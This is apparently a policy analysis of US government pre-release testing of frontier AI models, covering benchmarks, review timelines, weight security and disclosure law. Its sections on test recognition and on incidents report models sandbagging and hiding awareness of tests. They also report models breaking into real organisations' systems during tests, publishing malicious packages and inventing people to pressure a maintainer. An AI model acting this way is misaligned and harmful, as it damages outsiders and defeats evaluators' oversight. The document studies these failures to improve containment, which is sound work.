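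The newer checkpoint's result on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, is further evidence that it was better. It finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint, but with so few runs an equal score is weak evidence of equal ability.

Officials will often have to interpret a result with no successes at all. If the true success rate is p, a model fails n independent runs in a row with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

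p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | One-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26 per cent |
| 30 | About 9.5 per cent |
| 100 | About 3 per cent |

Even a 3 per cent success rate may be too high, because an attacker who tries 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

These intervals reflect only the variation between runs on one network, not how the model would do on a different one. The simulated network, "The Last Ones", was easier than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

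Zero Energy is more realistic, but a model's failure there is harder to interpret. If a model fails on a network with a planted route, testers know that it missed something, but Zero Energy has "no intentionally planted route to compromise" (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so a failure could have meant that there was nothing to find. AISI can read GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there as a sign of weaker ability only because the two Astra models got in.

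### The classified benchmark and its hidden threshold

Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

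The tasks are secret, but they probably resemble UK AISI's, in which models look for software flaws, write programs that exploit them and move through a network. There are good reasons to hide the tasks themselves. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without becoming equally good at the underlying skill. A task built around a real weakness in an American network would also help an attacker.

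The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell how much time to leave before a launch. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model did, but only after submitting it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls long used public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes something similar for AI.

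A drawback of a public threshold is that a developer could aim to score just below it. The developer could do so honestly, by training the model less on hacking, or by teaching the model to fail the kind of task the developer expects. A secret threshold makes both harder, though a company that submits one checkpoint after another and gets a yes or no each time will gradually work out the threshold.

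A reasonable compromise would be a second, unclassified test that developers can run themselves. Suppose officials run both tests on older models and find that every model above the secret threshold scored at least 60 on the unclassified one. They could then publish 50 as the score at which a developer should ask for a review. Some models would be reviewed unnecessarily, and officials would have to replace the questions as developers learned them. But developers would know months ahead whether to plan for a review.

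Many developers may not be subject to the review. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plans told Politico the vetting would focus on American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. The columnist argues that critics of the secrecy worry about the wrong thing because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He thinks nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start on what is coming. If he is right, the threshold may be more provisional than the word "classified" suggests.

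### The testers and the count of 40

CAISI draws on other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from agencies including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Its experts give CAISI regular feedback. A chemist at a national laboratory can judge whether an answer about a nerve agent is right, and CAISI's small staff could hardly include such a specialist for every field.

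CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The NIST announcement gives this figure straight after a sentence that covers testing before release, testing after release and "other research", so it is not a count of pre-release reviews alone. CAISI didn't break the total down by model, field or length. If all of the evaluations came after the first agreements of August 2024, the average is about two a month.

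The June order created a second group of testers but did not specify how the two groups should divide the work. A developer could have to answer the same questions from CAISI and the NSA in the same 30 days. The taskforce would be a good place for the two groups to agree on one schedule and one set of technical contacts.

### Thirty days or five

The timetable below is illustrative. It assumes that the tests exist already and that officials got enough notice to reserve staff.

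| Step | With 30 days | With 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version and check the environment | Days 1–2 | Day 1 |
| Screening tests | Days 3–5, in every field | Days 1–2, in the most worrying field |
| Long tasks | Days 4–15, with up to 100 runs of the most important ones | Days 2–4, with about 10 runs of one task |
| Expert probing | Days 6–15 | Days 2–4, with one or two experts |
| Draft findings | Urgent ones by day 7, the rest on day 16 | A call to the developer on day 4 |
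| Fixes by the developer | Days 8–21 | After the report |
| Retest | Days 22–26 | Dropped, or done after release |
| Final report | Days 27–30 | Day 5, a few pages |

With five days, officials have to give up all of the retesting and most of the breadth and reading time. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", so ten attempts can take up to a billion tokens. A team can't read nearly that much in two days, so it will have to rely on automated summaries and check a sample. Confirming the version is the one step officials shouldn't shorten much, because even careful results are useless if they are about the wrong model.

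A short review can still find a serious problem, as SecureBio's did within four days, but it is much less reliable for showing that there isn't one. After ten failed runs, the model's true success rate could still be one in four, and officials should report this instead of writing that the model "cannot" do the task. They should also ask to keep their access after release so that they can finish the tests they dropped.

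### Is 30 days the right length?

Accounts of the 90-day window in the unsigned May draft differ on whether the review would have been compulsory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the draft allowed up to 90 days, not that it required them. BGR, a lobbying firm, adds that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* also describes the 90-day window as part of a voluntary arrangement.

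Evaluators seldom publish how long they had a model. Neither of UK AISI's accounts of Mythos Preview gives the date the institute received it. SecureBio did publish its dates, which are useful even though it isn't a government body and covered only biology. It had 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after that. The updated versions arrived on day 11. Under a 14-day limit, SecureBio would have had three days to test them instead of seven. Officials who also have to cover cybersecurity and chemistry could test all three fields in parallel, but they would need more people.

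Supporters of a 90-day window can argue that some important work takes more than 30 days. A study of whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous needs volunteers, training and weeks of observation. A developer may have to retrain a model to fix a deep fault, and officials then have to restart their tests. Officials may also find that their best test is too easy for a new model, as Zero Energy was for the Astra models.

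The last of these is a weak argument for 90 days, because the institute needed five months to build that test. Officials can do much of the remaining slow work on earlier checkpoints or after release. A long review can also be out of date by the time it ends. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time experts take to do them, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace it grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and by more than half in 90. By the end of a 90-day review, a rival might have released a better model, and the developer would probably want to ship a newer checkpoint.

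Thirty days therefore looks long enough for officials who have prepared well and get honest notice, but not for those who start preparing on delivery. A fixed limit still works badly when tests turn up something unexpected, so the agreement could allow one extension of two or three weeks if they find a serious new danger. The officials would have to state in writing what they found and what they still need to do.

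### The cost to defenders

Review delays people who would use the model to fix software as well as those who would misuse it. The American window delays defenders more than necessary because its 30 days come before release to trusted partners, many of whom are defenders. By Anthropic's count, its Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or around 180 a day. A 30-day review before they got the model would have postponed more than 5,000 of those discoveries.

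The figure overstates the damage, since a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. The delay also does little harm unless attackers have a comparable model, either because a rival's is already in use or because someone has stolen one. Officials usually can't be sure whether either has happened.

Officials can shorten the wait for some defenders by giving them early access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the public got access on 9 July. De Mooy puts the limited stage at two weeks. Partners were therefore using the model while officials assessed it. Officials could similarly admit some defenders once the screening tests are complete, around day 6 of the timetable above. This first group should be small because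 officials wouldn't yet have looked for the model's worst behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can detect that it is being tested, for example because a simulated company has no real customers or the task resembles a published benchmark. It may then behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it treats the task as having no real consequences. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Each behavior distorts the results differently, and officials may not know which one they are seeing.

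Zvi notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often and sometimes didn't mention this in its written reasoning. Officials therefore can't rely on searching the reasoning for words like "test". He also worries about sandbagging, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests and did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biological tests. In SecureBio's tests, its scores rose by about three percentage points on virology questions but fell on molecular biology. The scores alone don't show whether those drops reflect changes in training, chance or the model hiding its abilities.

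Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same task in two versions, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible. If the model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of artificial runs and 20 per cent of realistic ones, they would need about 200 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably, which is feasible for short tasks but hard for long ones. A difference would show that the cues matter, but if there is none, the model may be behaving consistently or may have recognised both versions as tests.

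If the agreement gives them access, officials can compare the model's behaviour in their tests with the developer's logs from internal deployment. The logs record real use, where the model had fewer signs that it was being tested. A large gap between the two would be a good reason to extend the review.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

Officials test a model with particular tools and a limited token budget, and users may soon have better tools and larger budgets. Mythos Preview was still improving on "The Last Ones" when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest cyber tasks every time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. The institute also used simple software to run the models, and better software would probably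 have raised their scores.

Testers should therefore try several budgets and report how the score changes. If the score has levelled off, the result may hold for a while. If it is still climbing at the highest budget, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Testers can't foresee every new tool, but they can ask the developer for the best set-up its engineers use and test with that.

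Further training can change a model more. The second Mythos checkpoint had the same product name as the first but finished a simulated attack that the first couldn't, and AISI concluded from this that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". A review tied to the product name would have missed the change. The report should therefore tie its findings to one checkpoint and list the events that call for a new test, such as another large round of training or a tool that lets the model work much longer without help. After each such event, the developer can run the screening tests itself and send the scores to officials, who can then decide whether to repeat the long tasks.

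## Protecting models, test systems and findings

Each person, account and computer involved in a review gives a thief another way to gain access. A testing body has to protect its findings, any reduced-safeguard version of the model it can use, and the model weights if it holds a copy. Each needs its own protection because a thief would target each differently.

### What a thief could take

A thief who copies a model's weights can train away its safeguards and run it indefinitely. Foreign intelligence services are the most capable attackers, but the best-known leaks so far came through outsiders whom the developer had trusted. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, cites two of them. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral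 said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Government testers and their contractors would also be outsiders trusted with a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of outright theft of a model as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a spy agency that had stolen a model would be unlikely to disclose it.

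Model weights are harder to steal because the files are huge. RAND suggests limiting how much data a server holding them can send out, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. A model with 1 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. At that rate, a thief would need about 143 years to copy it out, compared with about seven minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. RAND advises a wide safety margin, since even a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous.

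Such a limit does not protect a reduced-safeguard version that runs on the developer's servers, because a thief with a stolen login can use it there. Charnock and colleagues also consider a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack. The developer can restrict the version to named people on named machines, require a hardware key as well as a password, and cap the number of requests. It should also be able to cut off an account within minutes.

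The findings may be the easiest to steal, since the most dangerous part can fit on a page, such as a list of the products a model broke into, a working exploit, or the wording that got past a filter. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the NSA. The attackers behind the WannaCry ransomware used one of them and, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

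Findings are much less dangerous once someone has fixed the flaw, so testers should tell whoever can fix it before they circulate the result. They can keep exploit code and exact prompts on a separate network for the few people who need to repeat the test. Everyone else can work from a summary that gives the scores and the kind of system attacked.

Secrets also leak by accident. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how a misconfigured content system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March 2026. Five days later, the company accidentally included the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update. A testing body working to a 30-day deadline could make the same kind of mistake.

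### Where to run the tests

If officials test on the developer's own systems, nobody has to make a new copy of the weights. But the developer can normally read the government's questions, because they reach its servers as plain text. The developer can promise not to log them, but officials have to trust that promise.

Even an honest company can accidentally include test questions in its training data, and later models will then score better than they should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Exposing classified test questions is a problem even if nobody trains on them, because a precise question about a weapon or a network reveals what the government knows.

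Officials who visit the developer's offices create a risk because they may pick up the know-how behind a model, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The developer can keep visitors in a review room away from the research teams, though this defeats part of the visit's purpose if they came to see how those teams work.

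In a government facility, officials can ask the model classified questions in private. But the developer can't see whether they have made an extra copy of the weights or lent the model to an intelligence agency. Its engineers may also need security clearances before they can go in to fix a server.

The third option is a secure enclave, which should keep both sides' information secret. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of this kind to combine one organisation's proprietary model with another's private questions. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. One set of questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another set.

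The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and each side checks that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved and releases the results to whichever side they chose beforehand. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys the key to everything in its memory.

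This protects both sides only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google supplied the model, ran the cloud and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. They also couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code, a limitation AVERI knowingly accepted. A government that wants an independent host will find few candidates, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have stakes in leading developers.

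RAND noted in 2024 that enclaves on graphics chips did not protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial chip makers still leave such attacks out of their plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore proposes special hardware to protect weights where an ordinary enclave isn't strong enough, such as in highly sensitive national security work.

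Nobody has yet shown that the method works for the largest models, which need many chips. The computing overhead is less than 5 per cent. According to Trask and colleagues, the legal agreements and the parties' review of each other's code are now the slow part, and officials should finish both before a review window opens.

| | Developer's systems | Government facility | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
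| Who could copy the weights? | The developer | The developer and government staff | Only the developer, if the hardware works as intended |
| Can the developer see the questions? | Yes, unless it keeps a promise not to look | No | No, if the hardware works as intended |
| Who sees the answers? | Usually both | Officials | Whoever the two sides chose beforehand |
| Who can stop the test? | The developer | Officials | Whoever set up the enclave |
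| Best use at present | Most tests, including long agent tasks | Classified questions | Secret question sets on smaller models |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks security levels for model weights by the kind of attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second factor at login, access logs |
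| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, security staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two-person approval of sensitive code, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four layers |
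| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolation from outside networks, armed guards, no one alone with the system, eight layers |

A testing body that only sends questions to the developer's servers has no weights to protect, so the security levels apply to it only by analogy. SL3 looks like a sensible minimum, because the body's own staff are among the threats and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. Findings about critical infrastructure deserve protection closer to SL4, since foreign intelligence services would want them.

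A body that holds the weights needs security at least as strong as the developer's, because a thief will go for the less secure copy. For the most capable models, that probably means RAND's SL4 or SL5. But SL4 bars third parties from accessing the weights and the protected system around them. A government tester is presumably a third party, so a developer that fully followed SL4 could not hand over a copy. It could still let officials use the model through a narrow interface.

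RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026, after working with security staff from leading developers. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

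The draft standard requires all outside data to be held in isolation while software and human reviewers screen it for attacks, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. This would cause trouble for government testers because many safety tests consist of such attempts. Unless the standard makes an exception, the reviewers would either block the tests or read the government's secret questions.

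Actual security practice is hard to judge. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. CBS News reported that the White House framework is confidential, so outsiders can't check what security the American reviews require.

### People, accounts and records

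At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The draft SL5 standard sorts people into five tiers and calls for interviews with candidates for the top two tiers and with their references. Government clearance checks can use records that private employers may not see, but they often take months, so a testing body should start the process long before it has a model to test.

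Charnock and colleagues point out that a contractor working for several developers may unintentionally pass one company's secrets to another. The contractor can set up what Brundage and colleagues call clean teams, whose members see confidential material but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

Accounts should expire on the last day of the review unless someone renews them. Under RAND's SL3, nobody has permanent access, and auditors in other industries already use temporary accounts that expire automatically. Each tester should get only the permissions their task requires. For example, a tester who needs only token probabilities shouldn't be able to fine-tune the model.

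Logs are harder to agree on because the developer wants to know what the testers did with its model, and officials don't want the developer to read their questions. The developer can log who connected, when, and how much data they sent and received, while officials keep the full text in a log that nobody can edit. The agreement can let both sides open the full log after a serious incident.

When the review ends, the developer should delete any questions it received, and officials should delete any weights. Each side should confirm in writing that it has cleared its backups too. Officials may need the tested checkpoint later to defend their results, but the developer can store it for them.

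Transcripts need particular care because they may contain stolen data. In one of Anthropic's tests in 2026, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in July that it could release only one transcript from its incidents for now, to protect the organisations affected.

The agreement should also settle who will notify any outsider harmed by a test, who will pay for the damage and who will carry insurance. In the United States, a victim can sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. But the law doesn't cover officials' discretionary decisions, which might include giving a model internet access, or the mistakes of independent contractors. If the agreement doesn't assign responsibility, the developer can blame the test environment while the testers blame the model, and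 the victim may have to sue both parties.

### Tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

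The tests used an environment run by Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three incidents.

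Irregular's chief executive helped to write RAND's security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, so the firm had expertise, but the two companies had not checked the connection carefully enough. RAND's SL4 includes a simple check that would probably have caught the error. A program inside the protected system keeps trying to reach the internet, so that staff find out if it gets through.

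UK AISI discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm but admits that several cases came close to causing it. A second testing organisation disclosed unsanctioned actions by models on the same day AISI published its report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

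The agents used the connection meant for downloading tools. They did not break out of the institute's sandbox, a point that Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also makes.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Testers should remove such leftovers between runs.

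AISI identifies several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or not to use the internet for purposes other than the task. AISI also relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only when data left through Tor, an anonymity network. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

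Both organisations now plan to monitor tests as they run. AISI's staff will have to justify internet access each time. The institute is also adding controls on what agents can reach and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic plans more rigorous checks on its contractors. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

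Clear instructions are worth giving, but they are not enough to make a test safe. In AISI's simulated test, GPT-6 Astra occasionally did not follow them. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Under tighter containment, a model may look weaker than it is because it can't download the tools it needs. Testers can avoid most of this problem by putting copies of common tools on a local server and blocking all other network access. If a test needs the live internet, someone with the authority to stop it should be watching.

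### Does government access make theft more likely?

Government access increases the risk that a model's weights will be stolen if the government takes its own copy. Suppose the developer's copy and the government's each have a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one is stolen is then almost 10 per cent.

Defenders of government access reply that a government brings counter-intelligence help that a company can't get elsewhere. If, to use invented figures, that help halved the risk to the developer's copy, the total risk would still be about 7.4 per cent with a second copy in government hands, compared with 2.5 per cent if the government gave the same help without taking a copy. The help is therefore a reason to work with the government on security, but a poor reason to give it the weights.

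Government help is valuable because a company has no lawful way to listen in on a foreign spy agency and may never learn that one of its engineers has been meeting an intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

In the United States, that kind of help would come from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA. A developer that opens its systems to CAISI doesn't automatically get warnings about spies, so it should ask for them in the agreement. The government could promise to tell a named person at the company, cleared in advance, whenever an agency learns of an attempt to steal the company's models.

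Testing a model through the developer's servers adds much less risk than creating a second copy of it, because the developer can cut off a stolen account. The findings are a bigger concern, because a government that tests every leading model holds records of weaknesses in all of them.

Each additional government with access means more people and computers to protect. Explaining the White House's reported request to hold new models back from Britain, a senior official said the administration first wanted to make sure American systems were secure, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, as writing that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

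Some caution about sharing is reasonable, but the official's argument was about patching American systems first, and the published remarks did not include a claim that Britain was likely to leak a model. If leaks were the worry, the two governments could agree on a security level that a testing body must meet, and British officials would know what they had to do to regain access.

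## Keeping trade secrets and deciding what the public learns

Good security protects a company's information from theft, but a journalist, a rival or a member of Congress can lawfully ask the government for it. Before a review starts, officials need to know what they must withhold, what they may release and what a court could make them hand over. They also have to decide how much to publish, because outsiders can't judge a review whose results stay secret.

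### Six kinds of information

The last column of the table refers mostly to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records. An agency can withhold a record only if it falls under at least one of the Act's nine exemptions.

| Information | Whom a leak would harm | Main protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The developer, because rivals could copy them | Exemption 4 (confidential business information) |
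| Capabilities | The developer, and the public if the details help an attacker | Exemption 4 for the developer's own results, Exemption 1 for classified ones |
| Release dates | The developer and ordinary investors | Exemption 4 until the announcement, plus insider-trading law |
| Security weaknesses | Everyone who uses the flawed software | Exemption 4 or Exemption 1 |
| Test questions | The government, which would have to write new ones | Exemption 1 if classified, otherwise weak |
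| Users' data in logs | The users | Exemption 6 (personal privacy) |

Agencies may have to release unclassified test questions under the Freedom of Information Act. They used to rely on the Act's Exemption 2 to withhold internal material that outsiders could exploit, but in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) the Supreme Court limited that exemption to personnel matters. Questions that belong to a contractor are better protected because they can count as the contractor's confidential business information.

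Users' data can create legal problems before anyone files a request. The Stored Communications Act bars many online services from voluntarily giving officials the contents of users' messages, but it is unsettled how far that ban covers conversations with a chatbot. Officials can mostly avoid the problem by asking for logs of the developer's own tests, or by having the developer remove users' conversations first.

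### How Exemption 4 works

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much each store took in through food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information could qualify without that assurance.

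Suppose a reporter asks CAISI for a developer's notice that it plans a training run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The agency would ask:

1. Is the figure commercial information from outside the government? It is.
2. Does the company keep it private? If the chief executive has given the figure in an interview, the exemption no longer protects it.
3. Did officials promise to keep it private, expressly or by their usual practice?
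4. Can the agency foresee harm from release? Congress added this condition in 2016, and courts have disagreed about what kind of harm counts since *Argus Leader*.
5. Can the agency black out the figure and release the rest of the notice? If so, it must.

The agency normally has to warn the company before it releases anything the company marked as confidential. The company can then object and, if the agency persists, sue to stop the release.

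The first step is harder for test results, because CAISI produced them itself. A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in 2023, when a passengers' group requested records on the return to service of Boeing's 737 MAX. The court let the aviation regulator withhold Boeing's filings and any of the regulator's own comments that would reveal their contents. That reasoning may not cover a score that reveals nothing about how the developer built the model. If CAISI and the developer sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a separate law lets the agency withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years.

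### The Trade Secrets Act and *Monsanto*

FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. Courts generally read the Act as covering at least as much as FOIA's Exemption 4, so officials can't waive that exemption just because they think the public ought to know.

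A company can't sue under the Act. The Act doesn't cover most contractors, and it is doubtful whether it covers people who have left the government. Officials should therefore have contractors and their own staff sign confidentiality agreements that the developer can enforce and that still apply after the job ends.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) deals with compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides registered. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, which the government can't take without paying for it. State law had created the property, but whether disclosure counted as a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto sent the data:

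- Before October 1972 the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and no claim.
- From then until September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Disclosing these data could be a taking.
- After that, the law said in advance which data the agency would use and disclose. Monsanto sent them anyway to get its registrations, so it had no claim.

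The Court added that the Trade Secrets Act alone was not an express promise of confidentiality. A developer that joins a voluntary review should therefore get such a promise in writing from someone with authority to make it.

The decision also helps people who want more publication. If Congress announced that officials would publish a summary of every future review, a company that then took part in exchange for some benefit would have a weak claim. A law requiring every company that sells a model to take part would be easier to challenge, because in a 2015 case about raisins the Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a government benefit.

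### Europe and California

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. This includes outside experts, whom American criminal law mostly does not cover. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

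Under the EU's separate law on access to documents, the Commission must release a document if an overriding public interest requires it, even if the release would harm a company's commercial interests. Exemption 4 has no such balancing test, so a reporter could in principle get a document from the Commission that an American agency would withhold.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it publishes. The developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report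 on incidents with anonymised totals, so the public will learn how many incidents there were but probably not which companies had them.

### Release dates and share prices

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have shareholders who care when the next model arrives. Zvi's *AI #192* reports that Anthropic filed the papers for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so it will soon have them too. Someone who knows a launch will slip by three months can sell the developer's shares before everyone else finds out, or buy shares in a rival that will face less competition.

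The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic U.S. senators sent on 3 August, describes what such knowledge might be worth. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Afterwards the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but an official who knew of the order the day before could perhaps have doubled his money by buying that company's shares, without owning anything connected to Anthropic.

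Such a trade would probably be illegal. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that federal officials may not trade on non-public information from their jobs. Regulators have also pursued people who used inside information about one company to trade in another. In 2024 a California jury found a drug company employee liable for buying options in a similar firm after learning that his employer was about to be sold.

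People can also bet on political and business events in prediction markets, and these bets are hard to police. NPR (2026) found a campaign staffer who had made thousands of dollars betting on their own candidate with inside information. Kalshi, the largest American market, responded by using election records to bar staffers from betting on their own campaigns. NPR then showed that people could evade the new check.

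A testing body can limit the temptation by telling fewer people. Most testers need to know only which weeks to keep free, and they can refer to the model by a code name. Anyone who learns the date should go on a register and stop trading in developers, chip makers and large cloud companies, or placing related bets, until a few days after the announcement. The ban should cover spouses and contractors. It should also cover officials who learn that the government will ask for a delay, because that request can move prices too.

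Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave government, they are permanently barred from representing a company before it on a particular matter they worked on as officials. But they may join the developer they tested, or its closest rival. A ban of six months to a year on joining any frontier developer would give most of what they know about unreleased models time to become outdated. With a longer ban, a small testing body might lose more recruits than the extra protection justifies.

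### Using test information for other purposes

Neither Exemption 4 nor the Trade Secrets Act generally stops one agency from sharing a company's file with another for official work. If a developer gives an agency a frank list of weaknesses for safety testing, the list may therefore reach a government buyer, an intelligence agency or a prosecutor.

Procurement officials have a good reason to want some of this information. An agency about to connect a model to its e-mail should know that strangers can hijack the model. It doesn't need the developer's costs or product plans, which would help it bargain over the price. Anthropic had a further reason to be careful about what it shared while the Pentagon was treating it as a supply-chain risk, since unfavourable test results could have supported the government's case.

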